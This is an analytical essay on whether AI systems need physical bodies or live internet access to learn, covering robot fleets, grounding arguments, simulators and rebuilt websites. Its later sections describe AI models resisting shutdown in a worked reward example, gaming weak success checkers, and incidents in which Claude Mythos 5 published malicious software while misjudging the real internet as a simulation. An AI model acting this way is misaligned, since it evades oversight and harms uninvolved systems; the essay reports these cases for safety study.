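This argument works only if the system has a body instead of network access. A robot with an internet connection can act both physically and online, and developers have good reasons to connect their robots.

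### Many bodies with one model

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on 16 two-armed robots at once. Four robots restocked groceries, and the other twelve packed shoes or made tea, juice and cocktails. Over four hours, the robots collected about 60 hours of experience between them, with people taking over when a robot needed correcting. A central computer trained the model on all the data and sent every robot a new version every 50 training steps. The average score reached 95%, but this includes partial credit on the longer tasks, where the average was 91%.

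Within the same afternoon, experience from one robot could thus change how all the others moved. *Learning from Fleet Experience* extended the method to 96 robots and found that larger fleets generally learned better, which gives companies a reason to connect as many as they can. The software keeps the fleet running when individual robots fail. In the largest run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to these faults.

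Running the same model on many robots also makes accidents more clustered. Suppose each version of a model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes a robot injure someone on the first icy day of winter. If 1,000 robots run separately trained versions with independent flaws, about ten people will get hurt. If they all run the same version, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt and a 1% chance that 1,000 people do. The expected number of injuries is ten in both cases, but if the shared version has the flaw, all 1,000 injuries happen at once, before anyone can learn from the first.

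Fleet learning could also spread bad habits. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators record only whether each attempt succeeded, and the model imitates movements from successful attempts. If a robot swings its arm through a space where someone might be standing but still packs the phone correctly, the attempt counts as a success, and other robots could learn the same swing. This is an inference from the design, since the published success rates would not reveal such a habit, but language models have learned similar shortcuts that their scores did not penalise.

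Sharing also has safety benefits. If one robot learns to avoid a hazard, the rest can avoid it without having their own accidents, and a developer can correct a fault everywhere with one update. Wang and colleagues' fleet would spread good and bad corrections equally quickly. Whether sharing improves safety overall depends largely on someone testing each version before every robot receives it, which is difficult when new versions arrive several times in an afternoon.

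The reply that robots are slow and local therefore holds for one machine but much less well for a fleet. The number of robots in a fleet still limits the harm it can do, and 16 robots in a laboratory cannot harm people across a country. But RAND cites a market forecast of 2.8 million mobile robots shipped by 2030. If large numbers of them shared a model and an update system, they would have much of the scale of software and could also hurt people directly.

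### What the body adds and what the network adds

| Risk | Contribution of the body | Contribution of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to someone nearby | Force, heat and sharp objects, faster than people can react | The same fault in many places at once |
| Physical tasks without human help | The ability to move and handle objects | Instructions from a distant attacker or program |
| Theft of data and damage to servers | Little, apart from mobile cameras and microphones | Almost all of it |
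| Copying and spreading | Little, until robots can build and repair each other | Copies at almost no cost |
| Hijacking of a whole fleet | Physical consequences | The attacker's way in |

A body most clearly adds the risk of immediate injury, which exists from the first day of practice. It also lets the system act physically without a human intermediary, but that risk grows as robots become more dexterous and reliable, so it is a weaker reason to keep hardware out of the earliest training. The network contributes more than the body to the risks of theft, copying and simultaneous failures.

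The two kinds of access also endanger different people. A robot that practises behind a fence, with no outside connection, can hurt only people within its reach, who have usually agreed to work there. When its developer sends what it has learned to robots in shops and homes, people near those robots take on some of the risk without having agreed to take part in training.

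## Whether learning needs a body or the real world

Developers might accept the risks of physical hardware or live internet access if a system could not learn what it needs without them. Many philosophers and AI researchers think it can't. Most of them appeal to grounding, the link between a system's internal states and what those states are about. They disagree about what would supply this link, with answers ranging from pictures to a living body.

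### Arguments for contact with the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad thought the rule-based AI programs of the time had the same problem. They could relate symbols only to other symbols, and their output had meaning only because people interpreted it.

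His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he proposed two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what objects project onto the sensors, and a system can compare them to judge how alike two things are. Categorical representations keep only the features that identify a kind of thing. Together they would ground a basic set of symbols, which the system could combine to build the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

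In his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad puts the basic set of words at around 1,000, based on research into how dictionary definitions depend on one another. Someone who knows "plant", "eat" and "round" can learn "fruit" from a definition, and then "apple". But the first 1,000 words need direct grounding, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they name. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he therefore distinguishes a Turing test of conversation alone from one that also covers robotic abilities. He thinks a language model that was also a robot might mean what it said if it came close to passing the robotic test.

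The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for bodies in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around, but only a tiny fraction of that time to get from there to language and mathematics. Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning should be fairly simple to add afterwards. He also argued that a robot doesn't need a detailed internal model of its surroundings, because it can look at them again. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which linked sensing directly to movement.

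Brooks was right that perception and movement are hard. Language models could write essays and solve mathematics problems before robots could reliably fold laundry. But this also counts against his view that engineers would have to build perception and movement before reasoning, since language models developed reasoning without a robot body.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding argument to language models in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the expressions, so a system that learns from text alone has nothing to relate them to. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways who message each other in English. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts sending replies itself.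 Bender and Koller expected it to fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never encountered the objects involved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. These models are trained on far more than two people's messages, and their training text very likely includes instructions for building catapults. The prediction has therefore held up poorly for models trained on enough text. Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning, but that would matter less to a developer whose model can do the task.

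In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue on more practical grounds that developers are running out of high-quality human data and that a system trained to imitate people will not get far beyond what people know. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which improves as the agent does. They also want rewards to come from measured effects, such as a user's heart rate in a fitness programme, instead of a person's opinion of a plan.

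One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using feedback from a program that checked whether each step was valid. This is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof needed neither a body nor any contact with the world outside DeepMind's computers.

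### The kitten carousel

Advocates of embodiment often cite a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised pairs of kittens largely in the dark and gave them a few hours a day in a lit carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. Its movements drove a small gondola that carried the other kitten past the same stripes without letting it walk.

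Later, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws as a surface came near, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens that had ridden in the gondola generally did not. They caught up within days once they could move freely in the light, so the carousel had not permanently damaged their vision.

Paolo and colleagues treat this as a demonstration that active interaction shapes cognitive abilities, but later work suggests another explanation. Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had moving toy cars to watch. The passengers in the carousel may have done badly partly because they had little reason to pay attention. For weeks, moving their legs had also changed nothing they saw, which could have taught them not to use vision to guide their movements. The two kittens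 in each pair also saw only roughly the same things, since both could move their eyes.

The result is even harder to apply to machines. The tests measured whether kittens could use vision to guide movement, which is very different from understanding language. The passenger kittens also had no information about the walking kittens' leg movements, which a machine could be given.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement command the brain sends. In their thought experiment, a neural network trains on the lifetime recordings of millions of people and learns to predict what comes next. A recording of the walking kitten in the carousel would include its leg movements and how they changed its view. The network would get the pairing of movement and sight that the passenger kitten lacked, without moving anything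 itself.

A model can learn things from recorded actions that it can't learn from recorded scenes alone. Suppose a model sees thousands of pictures of a room in which the lamp and the fan are always both on or both off. The lamp's switch might control both, or the fan's switch might. Both explanations fit the pictures equally well, however many the model sees. Pressing the lamp's switch would show which is right, but so would a video of someone else pressing it. A model that can act has the advantage of choosing which switch to press, whereas a collection of recordings may never include the informative test.

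### What models learn from text and images

Early tests showed that text-only models had learned more about the physical world than one might expect from the grounding argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments from 2022 in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models the red, green and blue values of a few named colours, then asked for the values of others. GPT-3, a model from 2020, did well. It also learned directions such as left and north from a few examples in a grid drawn with text characters, and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grid. Rotating the grid improves the test because the model can't succeed by repeating whatever usually appears near the word "north".

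In another study, models did better than chance at predicting the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border, and larger models were more accurate. Researchers also found that the internal representations of 12 language models resembled those of 14 models trained only on images, closely enough for a simple linear formula to translate between them. The resemblance grew with the size of the models.

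Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a matching structure is not enough for a model's internal states to refer to anything. For example, a list of the distances between cities fixes the shape of a map, but someone could still rotate the map, flip it over or slide it across the page without changing any of the distances. To place every city correctly, a reader needs the true positions of three that don't lie on one line. Patel and Pavlick's examples served as similar reference points for colours and directions, and Harnad's 1,000 words are meant to do so for a whole language. If text already captures most of the structure, a fairly small amount of sensory data might be enough to connect that structure to the world.

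To study what text leaves out, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands. The models agreed with people most on the general qualities, less on the senses and least on movement. Models that had also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual qualities.

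The benefit of images suggests that recorded data can fill some of the gap, though the comparison is imperfect because the models differed in other ways, such as size and training method. The weak results on movement are the best evidence here for a body, but the test measured how well the models reproduced human reports. A robot with wheels and a gripper might learn a lot about movement and still differ from people in rating how much an experience involves the feet.

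Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, link models' failure to recognise certain images to their lack of a body. A point-light display marks the joints of a human figure with about a dozen dots, and people see the figure immediately. Gemini 2.0 mistook one for a constellation. Some later models recognised the figure, but turning the picture by 20 degrees confused all three models in that test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also did much worse than people on moving displays.

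UCLA Health's press release about this work, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also notes that newborns can recognise the figures. Newborns have never walked and have barely seen anyone walk, so the ability probably owes more to evolution than to practice. Google also improved Gemini's performance between versions without giving it a body. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better designs to fix many such failures, and the models they tested are now at least a year old.

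Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 built for spatial planning and reasoning, reportedly completed about twice as many robot tasks without task-specific training as the ordinary Gemini 2.0. This shows that general training had left out a good deal about space, but not how much of the improvement required data from real robots.

### Learning from the results of actions

The best recent evidence for learning by acting comes from software. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models that only imitated experts with models that also tried other actions and observed the results. A model trained only by imitation gets no data on the results of its own mistakes, which makes it harder to learn to recover from them.

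The researchers began with expert demonstrations of a task. In each situation s, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and the software carried them out and recorded the new situation s′ that followed each action a. One method trained the model to predict these results, with the penalty

−log p(s′ | s, a)

This is the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, but the model now predicts text that describes the consequences of its own action. On a flight-booking page, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. It then trained on the expert's actions as usual. In the other method, the model compared the results of its action with the results of the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trained on that explanation. Neither method used a reward.

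Both methods beat imitation in all eight test environments and for all three models in the main comparison. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta.

| Task | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying products in a simulated shop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Planning a trip | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Household tasks, described in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
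| Household tasks unlike those in training | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Navigating realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the simulated shop, models that learned from results needed an eighth of the expert demonstrations to beat a model that imitated all of them. Seeing the results seems to have mattered. When the model wrote explanations of the experts' actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to explanations that may have contained invented facts.

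These results are fairly strong evidence that feedback from acting helps, though the gains varied and success on the website tasks remained low. The comparisons don't show whether recordings of another model's mistakes would have worked as well. They also aren't evidence that learning needs a physical body, since even the household tasks were text-only.

Live access would not necessarily provide better feedback. Zhang and colleagues note that a real website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. A developer running a copy of the site can check each field and then reset the page. An agent that submitted a thousand forms to real websites might learn very little from most of them, and it would trouble the people who run those sites.

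### Grounding at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the idea that a system needs its own senses or body for its internal states to refer to things. They first object that Harnad's solution only links one internal representation to another. Connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog doesn't explain why the image is about dogs.

They draw their answer from philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. For an internal state to represent something under these theories, it must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection, which makes error possible. Certain neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so it is an error if one fires when there is no edge, whereas smoke without a fire is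 not an error because smoke has no function of indicating fire.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can meet both conditions, though they don't claim that such a model understands anything. Its text comes from people who have seen and handled the things they write about, so a causal chain runs from the world through those people to the model. Most people know about enriched uranium only through other people, yet they can refer to it. The function can come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If they rank answers partly by truthfulness, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false one counts as a failure.

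In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad objects that not all grounding can be indirect. He accepts that people learn most words from other words, but says they can do so only because they have grounded enough words directly. Turing cited Helen Keller as evidence that someone can learn without sight or hearing, but Harnad points out that she could still build on direct experience. A language model has no such experience. The uranium example therefore shows that a system with some direct grounding can extend it through testimony, but leaves open whether testimony alone can ground a system that has none.

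In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023), Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, challenges the other condition. The theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on work well for a frog, whose ancestors survived because they struck at real flies rather than shadows. A language model faces no such test, because its training selects for text that human raters like. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters.

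This objection is strongest where raters can't check the answers. If they reward a confident falsehood because it sounds right, training selects for answers that sound right. The objection is weaker where something other than opinion decides the reward, such as when a computer runs a model's program and it fails. Such tests give the model a kind of direct contact with facts about software, but not with facts about physical objects such as apples. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that language models now more often handle several kinds of data and work with tools. The original picture of a system limited to text fits many of these models poorly.

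It may be impossible to settle the dispute over meaning by testing models' output. Cojocariu holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. If so, an ungrounded model could do anything in conversation that a grounded one could, and improving its answers would be a poor reason to take risks to ground it.

Cojocariu also thinks the order of learning matters, which most of the other arguments don't address. He thinks learning must begin with encounters with things and only then attach words to them, as a child gets to know cats before learning the word "cat". On this view, giving a body to a finished language model would be too late. His evidence is about how infants learn, and he acknowledges that even their first encounters and first labels are tightly intertwined. Many current robots learn in the opposite order, starting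 with text and images from the web. They can still learn to make espresso, though Cojocariu could reply that this is skill without meaning. Harnad is more flexible, since he would give a language model a chance if it were also a robot and doesn't require the robot to come first.

### Whether a body would make a system safer

Some researchers want AI systems to have bodies for safety as well as understanding. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades, has long proposed teaching a young system through physical or virtual interaction with people. In a 2012 paper with Joel Pitt on making such systems friendlier, he recommended ethical instruction suited to each stage of the system's development, much as parents teach children. But children are born with many dispositions that upbringing builds on, including a need for affection and some sensitivity to other people's distress. An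 AI system might learn to behave well around its teachers without acquiring similar dispositions.

Paolo and colleagues cite the software that chooses what users see on social media as an unusual example of a system that learns among people. It adapts to each person through constant interaction, which they think brings it closer to embodiment than a language model and gives it more natural opportunities for alignment. They also concede that it poses greater risks and can encourage addiction or spread harmful content. The software learned what kept people looking at the screen, which was often different from what was good for them, so it is a poor example of learning safely from live contact.

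Kadambi and colleagues make a more specific proposal in *Neuron* (April 2026). They distinguish external embodiment (interaction with the world) from internal embodiment (continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own state). Hunger, fatigue and pain help keep a person's body within safe limits, and current models have no equivalent. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, told UCLA Health that without internal consequences a system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi similarly contrasts AI systems with living things, which have to keep themselves stable and estimate risks.

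Models are penalized for mistakes, but only during training. In pretraining, a model that gives the true next word a probability of 1% receives a penalty of about 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 50%, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A released model receives no penalty for a wrong answer. The proposal would add a signal that continues while the model is in use.

The safety claim is an argument with no experimental support. The most relevant result that Kadambi and colleagues cite comes from simulated agents that had to keep an internal variable, such as energy, near a target. The agents helped each other only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's distress affected the other. This suggests self-regulation alone doesn't make a system care about others. Some people are cruel or reckless even though they have bodies and regulate their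 internal states.

A more serious worry is that a system with a stake in its own condition has a reason to protect itself from its developers. In a simple version of such regulation, an agent has an internal variable h with a target h*, and earns a reward for moving closer to it:

reward = (h before − h*)² − (h after − h*)²

Suppose h is energy and its target is 10. An agent that recharges from 6 to 9 earns 4² − 1² = 15 points. An agent at 10 that counts being switched off as an energy of 0 would lose 100 points if it were shut down. It would then refuse a task worth 20 points that ended in its shutdown, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch. Designers could leave shutdown out of the calculation, but the agent would then have no stake in its own survival.

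Some researchers come close to proposing this stake. Paolo and colleagues write that embodied agents should "prioritize their continued existence", along with their ties to people. Kadambi and colleagues propose tests that require a model to rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its task, so a model would score well by putting its internal stability first. That is close to the behaviour developers would least want in a robot they were trying to turn off. Turner and colleagues' theorem suggests that many goals already give an optimal agent some reason to avoid shutdown, so adding a separate motive to survive seems unwise.

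The more promising part of the proposal needs neither a survival motive nor a body. According to UCLA Health, the internal variables could track uncertainty, confidence and processing load without copying human biology. McNulty reports that such a system might withhold an answer or look for more information when unsure. It would need limits, because an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty might search for information where it had no permission to look. But developers could test this part of the proposal in an ordinary language model on their own machines.

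### Which requirement the evidence supports

People who argue for "embodiment" may want an AI system to have sensory data, feedback from its actions, a physical body or unrestricted access to the world. These require different levels of access, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Possible requirement | What the evidence supports | Least access that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
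| Sensory data | Images improve what models know about how things look | Fixed data, such as recorded images and sound |
| Feedback from action | Seeing the results of their own actions improves models' performance at multi-step tasks | A simulated or copied world |
| A physical body | Practice on hardware improves physical skills, but there is little evidence that it is necessary for understanding | Hardware in an enclosed space |
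| Unrestricted access | None of the experiments tested it | Live access with the power to act, or hardware in public places |

The evidence is strongest for feedback from action, because Zhang and colleagues varied whether models saw the consequences of their actions and measured the difference. The evidence for sensory data is fairly good, though it relies more on comparisons between models that differ in several ways. The experiments show that each helps, but they don't show that learning is impossible without it.

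A physical body is clearly useful for learning physical skills. Physical Intelligence's robots produced much more after practising on real laundry and coffee machines, and a simulated body can only partly replace such practice. This is a good reason to let a robot practise on hardware at some point, but it doesn't show that this practice must come first. It is a much weaker reason to give a body to a system that will write software or answer questions.

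Even the strongest arguments for giving AI systems bodies rarely require unrestricted access to the world. A robot confined to a kitchen and a garden could learn to recognise and handle the things named by many of Harnad's 1,000 basic words. One robot from Brooks's group wandered around a laboratory collecting empty drink cans. A system that learned from people, as Goertzel proposes, could do so in a supervised room.

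Silver and Sutton's argument comes closest to requiring open world access. No recording or simulation can reveal how a new drug affects patients if nobody knows yet. But researchers could decide which of an agent's proposed trials to run and give it the results. The agent would learn more slowly this way, and only from the experiments that people agreed to run.

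## Training in simulated and copied worlds instead

A system can get feedback on its actions without acting on the real world. Robots can practise in a physics simulator, and web agents can practise on rebuilt or stored websites. Each substitute leaves something out, and the omissions affect what the system fails to learn or learns wrongly.

### From simulator to robot

To teach a robot a skill in simulation, engineers first build a software model of the robot and its surroundings, with the shape and mass of each part and equations for how the parts move and collide. They can't measure everything exactly, so they don't settle on a single value for quantities such as friction. Before each practice attempt, the software draws friction, masses and motor strength at random from a plausible range. If the robot uses cameras, it also varies the colours and lighting. Engineers call this domain randomisation.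 If θ stands for one set of draws, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all of them:

maximize E over θ of E[r₁ + r₂ + … | θ]

After training, the engineers copy the policy to the real robot and count its successes. Where it fails, they correct the simulator or widen the ranges and train again, or let the robot finish learning on hardware.

Xue Bin Peng and colleagues tried this in 2017 with a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 quantities, including the puck's mass and friction. Their policy had a memory, so it could infer the puck's properties from how it first moved. It succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 89% of the time on the real arm, while a policy trained without randomisation failed all ten attempts on the real arm. The method clearly worked, though the 89% comes from only 28 attempts, so the true rate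 could be between about 72% and 98%.

The sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a system moves from simulation to the real world, can be much larger for harder tasks. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block in its fingers to a series of requested positions. The median run in simulation reached 50 positions in a row, the most the test allowed, while the median run on the real hand reached 13. A block held in several fingers touches them in many places at once, and small errors in the simulated contacts add up.

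### Learned world models

Materials like cloth and food are difficult to simulate with hand-written equations. A world model instead learns from data how they behave. Given a situation and an action, it predicts the next situation. To plan, a robot uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues described in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a version of it to predict the effects of an action, using about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, and gave it each goal as a photograph. The arms always reached the right place, but they grasped a cup in only 65% of attempts and a box in 25%.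 Choosing each action took about 16 seconds. Moving the camera could also make the predictions less accurate.

Errors accumulate in longer plans because each prediction starts from the previous one. If 2% of predictions contain a serious error, a 10-step plan has an 82% chance of avoiding one, but a 100-step plan has only a 13% chance.

V-JEPA 2's developers used only fixed data until they tested it, so a world model can reduce the access a robot needs during training. But a world model's predictions are least reliable for actions that nobody recorded. If no recording shows a robot's arm swinging toward a person, the model has little basis for predicting what would happen.

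### Rebuilt websites

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, describe a similar approach for web agents. They give screenshots of a real site to a coding agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent writes a working imitation, with a database of made-up records and a set of commands for inspecting it. It then tests the imitation in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. This takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site on average, including creating the tasks.

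A language model writes the tasks, each with a program that finds the right answer. One task, on an imitation of an apartment-rental site, is to find the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program gets the answer directly from the database, while the web agent has to use the ordinary pages and can't see the database commands. A checker then compares the two answers. Developers can reset the site after every attempt.

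The researchers let two small models attempt the tasks and trained them to imitate the attempts that passed. They then tested the models on 220 tasks on real websites that had not been part of the training.

| Model | Before training | After training on rebuilt sites |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2% (29 tasks) | 20.5% (45 tasks) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.4% (25 tasks) | 24.5% (54 tasks) |

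So practice on imitations carries over to real sites, though both models still failed most tasks. The evidence is stronger for Llama than for Qwen, whose gain of 16 tasks is only about twice what chance would typically produce. Qwen also got worse at the hardest tasks, falling from 11.6% to 7.0%. Llama did almost as well after training on an existing set of recorded agent data (24.1%), but Chae and colleagues think the data overlap with the test.

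They also argue that the gap between imitation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the imitation works in the same way as the original. This is plausible, since a button either submits a form or doesn't, while simulated friction can be slightly wrong. But the condition is hard to meet: the coding agent failed to rebuild 39 of 136 sites, and sites that serve video or documents are harder to reproduce. The database commands also exclude payments and personal information to limit misuse, so a model trained this way may get little practice with actions where a mistake would cost someone money.

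### Stored copies of the web

An offline copy of the web keeps real pages but not the programs that produced them. A crawler visits sites in advance and saves what their servers send back, and an index records which words appear on which pages. When a model searches, the software consults the index, and when the model follows a link, the software returns the saved page if there is one, so no request reaches the original site.

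In October 2026, OpenAI described a version it calls an "offline world". Lowyat.NET quotes the company's description of a "vast set of indexed and cached web content". Campbell says models still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code. OpenAI has published much less about how well models learn there than Chae and colleagues published about their imitations.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a search feature for customers that also relies on stored pages. ChatGPT may be unable to retrieve a page that is missing from the index or cache. OpenAI recommends the feature for research on stable topics, but not for work that needs up-to-the-minute information or guaranteed access to a particular page. Missing pages are a bigger problem for tasks that need several pages. If each page has a 95% chance of being in the copy, there is about a 60% chance that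 all the pages for a ten-page task will be there.

A saved page also can't process a form, because the program that handles it is on the original server, so developers need something else for tasks such as booking a flight. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI uses simulated internet environments alongside the saved pages. Together they could cover most of what an agent does in a browser, because the agent could read real text on the saved pages and take actions on the simulated sites.

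| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Movement, collisions and any number of harmless falls | Exact friction and contact, and most of the variety of a real home |
| Learned world model | Patterns in real recordings, including things that are hard to program | Accuracy in long plans, and the results of actions nobody recorded |
| Rebuilt website | Clicking, filling in forms and changing stored data | Real content, and functions that the developers left out |
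| Offline web copy | Searching, reading and following links through real text | Fresh content, missing pages and anything the original server would have done |

Simulated and copied worlds don't include real people. If an agent edits an encyclopedia article in a copy, no other editor will object, and if it sends a rude email, nobody will be hurt. Developers can have a language model play the editor or the recipient, but that only tests the agent against the reactions that model produces.

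### Errors that earn rewards

If exploiting an error in a simulator leads to a higher score, training can teach the system to depend on that error. A 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues describes simulated creatures that evolved to twitch rapidly. The twitching accumulated small errors in the physics calculations, which moved the creatures at impossible speeds. Domain randomisation can reduce the problem if an error appears only under some settings, because a policy that depends on the error will fail under the others.

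In web tasks, the error is often in the check for success. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, gives the example of a checker that only tests whether the agent submitted a form. The agent will learn to submit forms with the wrong details. Verma recommends giving the reward only if the agent reached the right page, entered the right values and produced the intended result.

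Such checks are hard to get right even with full access to the database. Four graduate students reviewed a sample of Chae and colleagues' tasks and judged the automatic checker correct in only 76% of cases. Most of the errors occurred because resetting a site changed its made-up records, so the stored answer no longer matched. Rerunning the program that finds the answer can fix this.

Wrongly passing failed attempts does the most damage when an agent is weak. Suppose an agent succeeds at 13% of tasks, and a checker passes every success along with 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker will pass 130 successes and 87 failures. If a model is trained to imitate the passed attempts, 40% of its examples will be failures.

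A model can also pick up habits from the design of its practice tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model was also writing the notes in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks. The notes were harmless, but a model that has learned to please an imaginary reviewer may behave differently when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

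### Safety that fails to transfer

Engineers usually measure the sim-to-real gap by how often a robot completes its task, which may not show whether it remains safe. Suppose a household robot learns in simulation to move at one metre per second and start braking 15 centimetres from a person. If μ is the friction between its wheels and the floor, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. On a dry floor with μ = 0.6, the robot stops in about 9 centimetres. On a wet floor with μ = 0.2, it needs about 26 centimetres and hits the person. It might still deliver the cup it was carrying, so its success rate would not reveal the problem. If the simulator had included wet floors and penalised collisions, the robot could have learned to slow down.

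Simulation is also safer, since developers can have a virtual child run in front of the robot thousands of times. But what the robot learns applies to real children only to the extent that the virtual child moves like them.

Software agents have a similar problem. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour as serious as that in the incidents. It has since added such an exercise, but expects that other gaps remain.

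### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

A model that has practised only in artificial worlds might mistake the real one for another exercise, even if it reasons well. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments it has encountered were artificial, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in an artificial environment. The probability that it is on the real internet is still 100/(100 + 999), or about 9%.

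In some of Anthropic's incidents, models kept concluding that the real internet was simulated despite strong evidence against it. An internal research model spent significant time testing its connection and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When real security scanners installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious software, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. In its written reasoning, it described 72% of the results of its actions as simulated, clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet, and ignored the question for the rest. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged 79% of them real.

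Those copies had been through the same training, so an expectation that every world is artificial can't fully explain the mistake. The model in the incident had also been told that it had no internet access, and it had already committed to a plan. Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the malicious software, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might do so. That share fell to about 15% long before the model published anything.

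Anthropic did not find a single cause in the model's training. It found some examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning records, but these did not become more common as training went on. The case therefore shows that a model can dismiss good evidence that it is in the real world, but it does not show that practice in simulations causes this.

Correcting a model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation may not be enough to change its behaviour. Mythos 5 changed course only when the evidence that its environment was real was unambiguous. Even when plainly told that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of reruns.

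Developers can make good behaviour depend less on the model's guess about whether it is in a simulation by penalising simulated attacks on uninvolved companies just as they would real ones. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open. But an instruction can lose its effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

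### Staged exposure

Developers can also increase access in steps and test the system before each one. Verma sets out such a sequence for a web agent.

| Stage | Environment | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | Recorded attempts | No | No |
| Learning which of two actions is better | Records and safety verdicts | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A sandbox or imitation site | No | No |
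| Final testing | Dry-run mode | No | Possibly |
| Ordinary use | The live site | Only within limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

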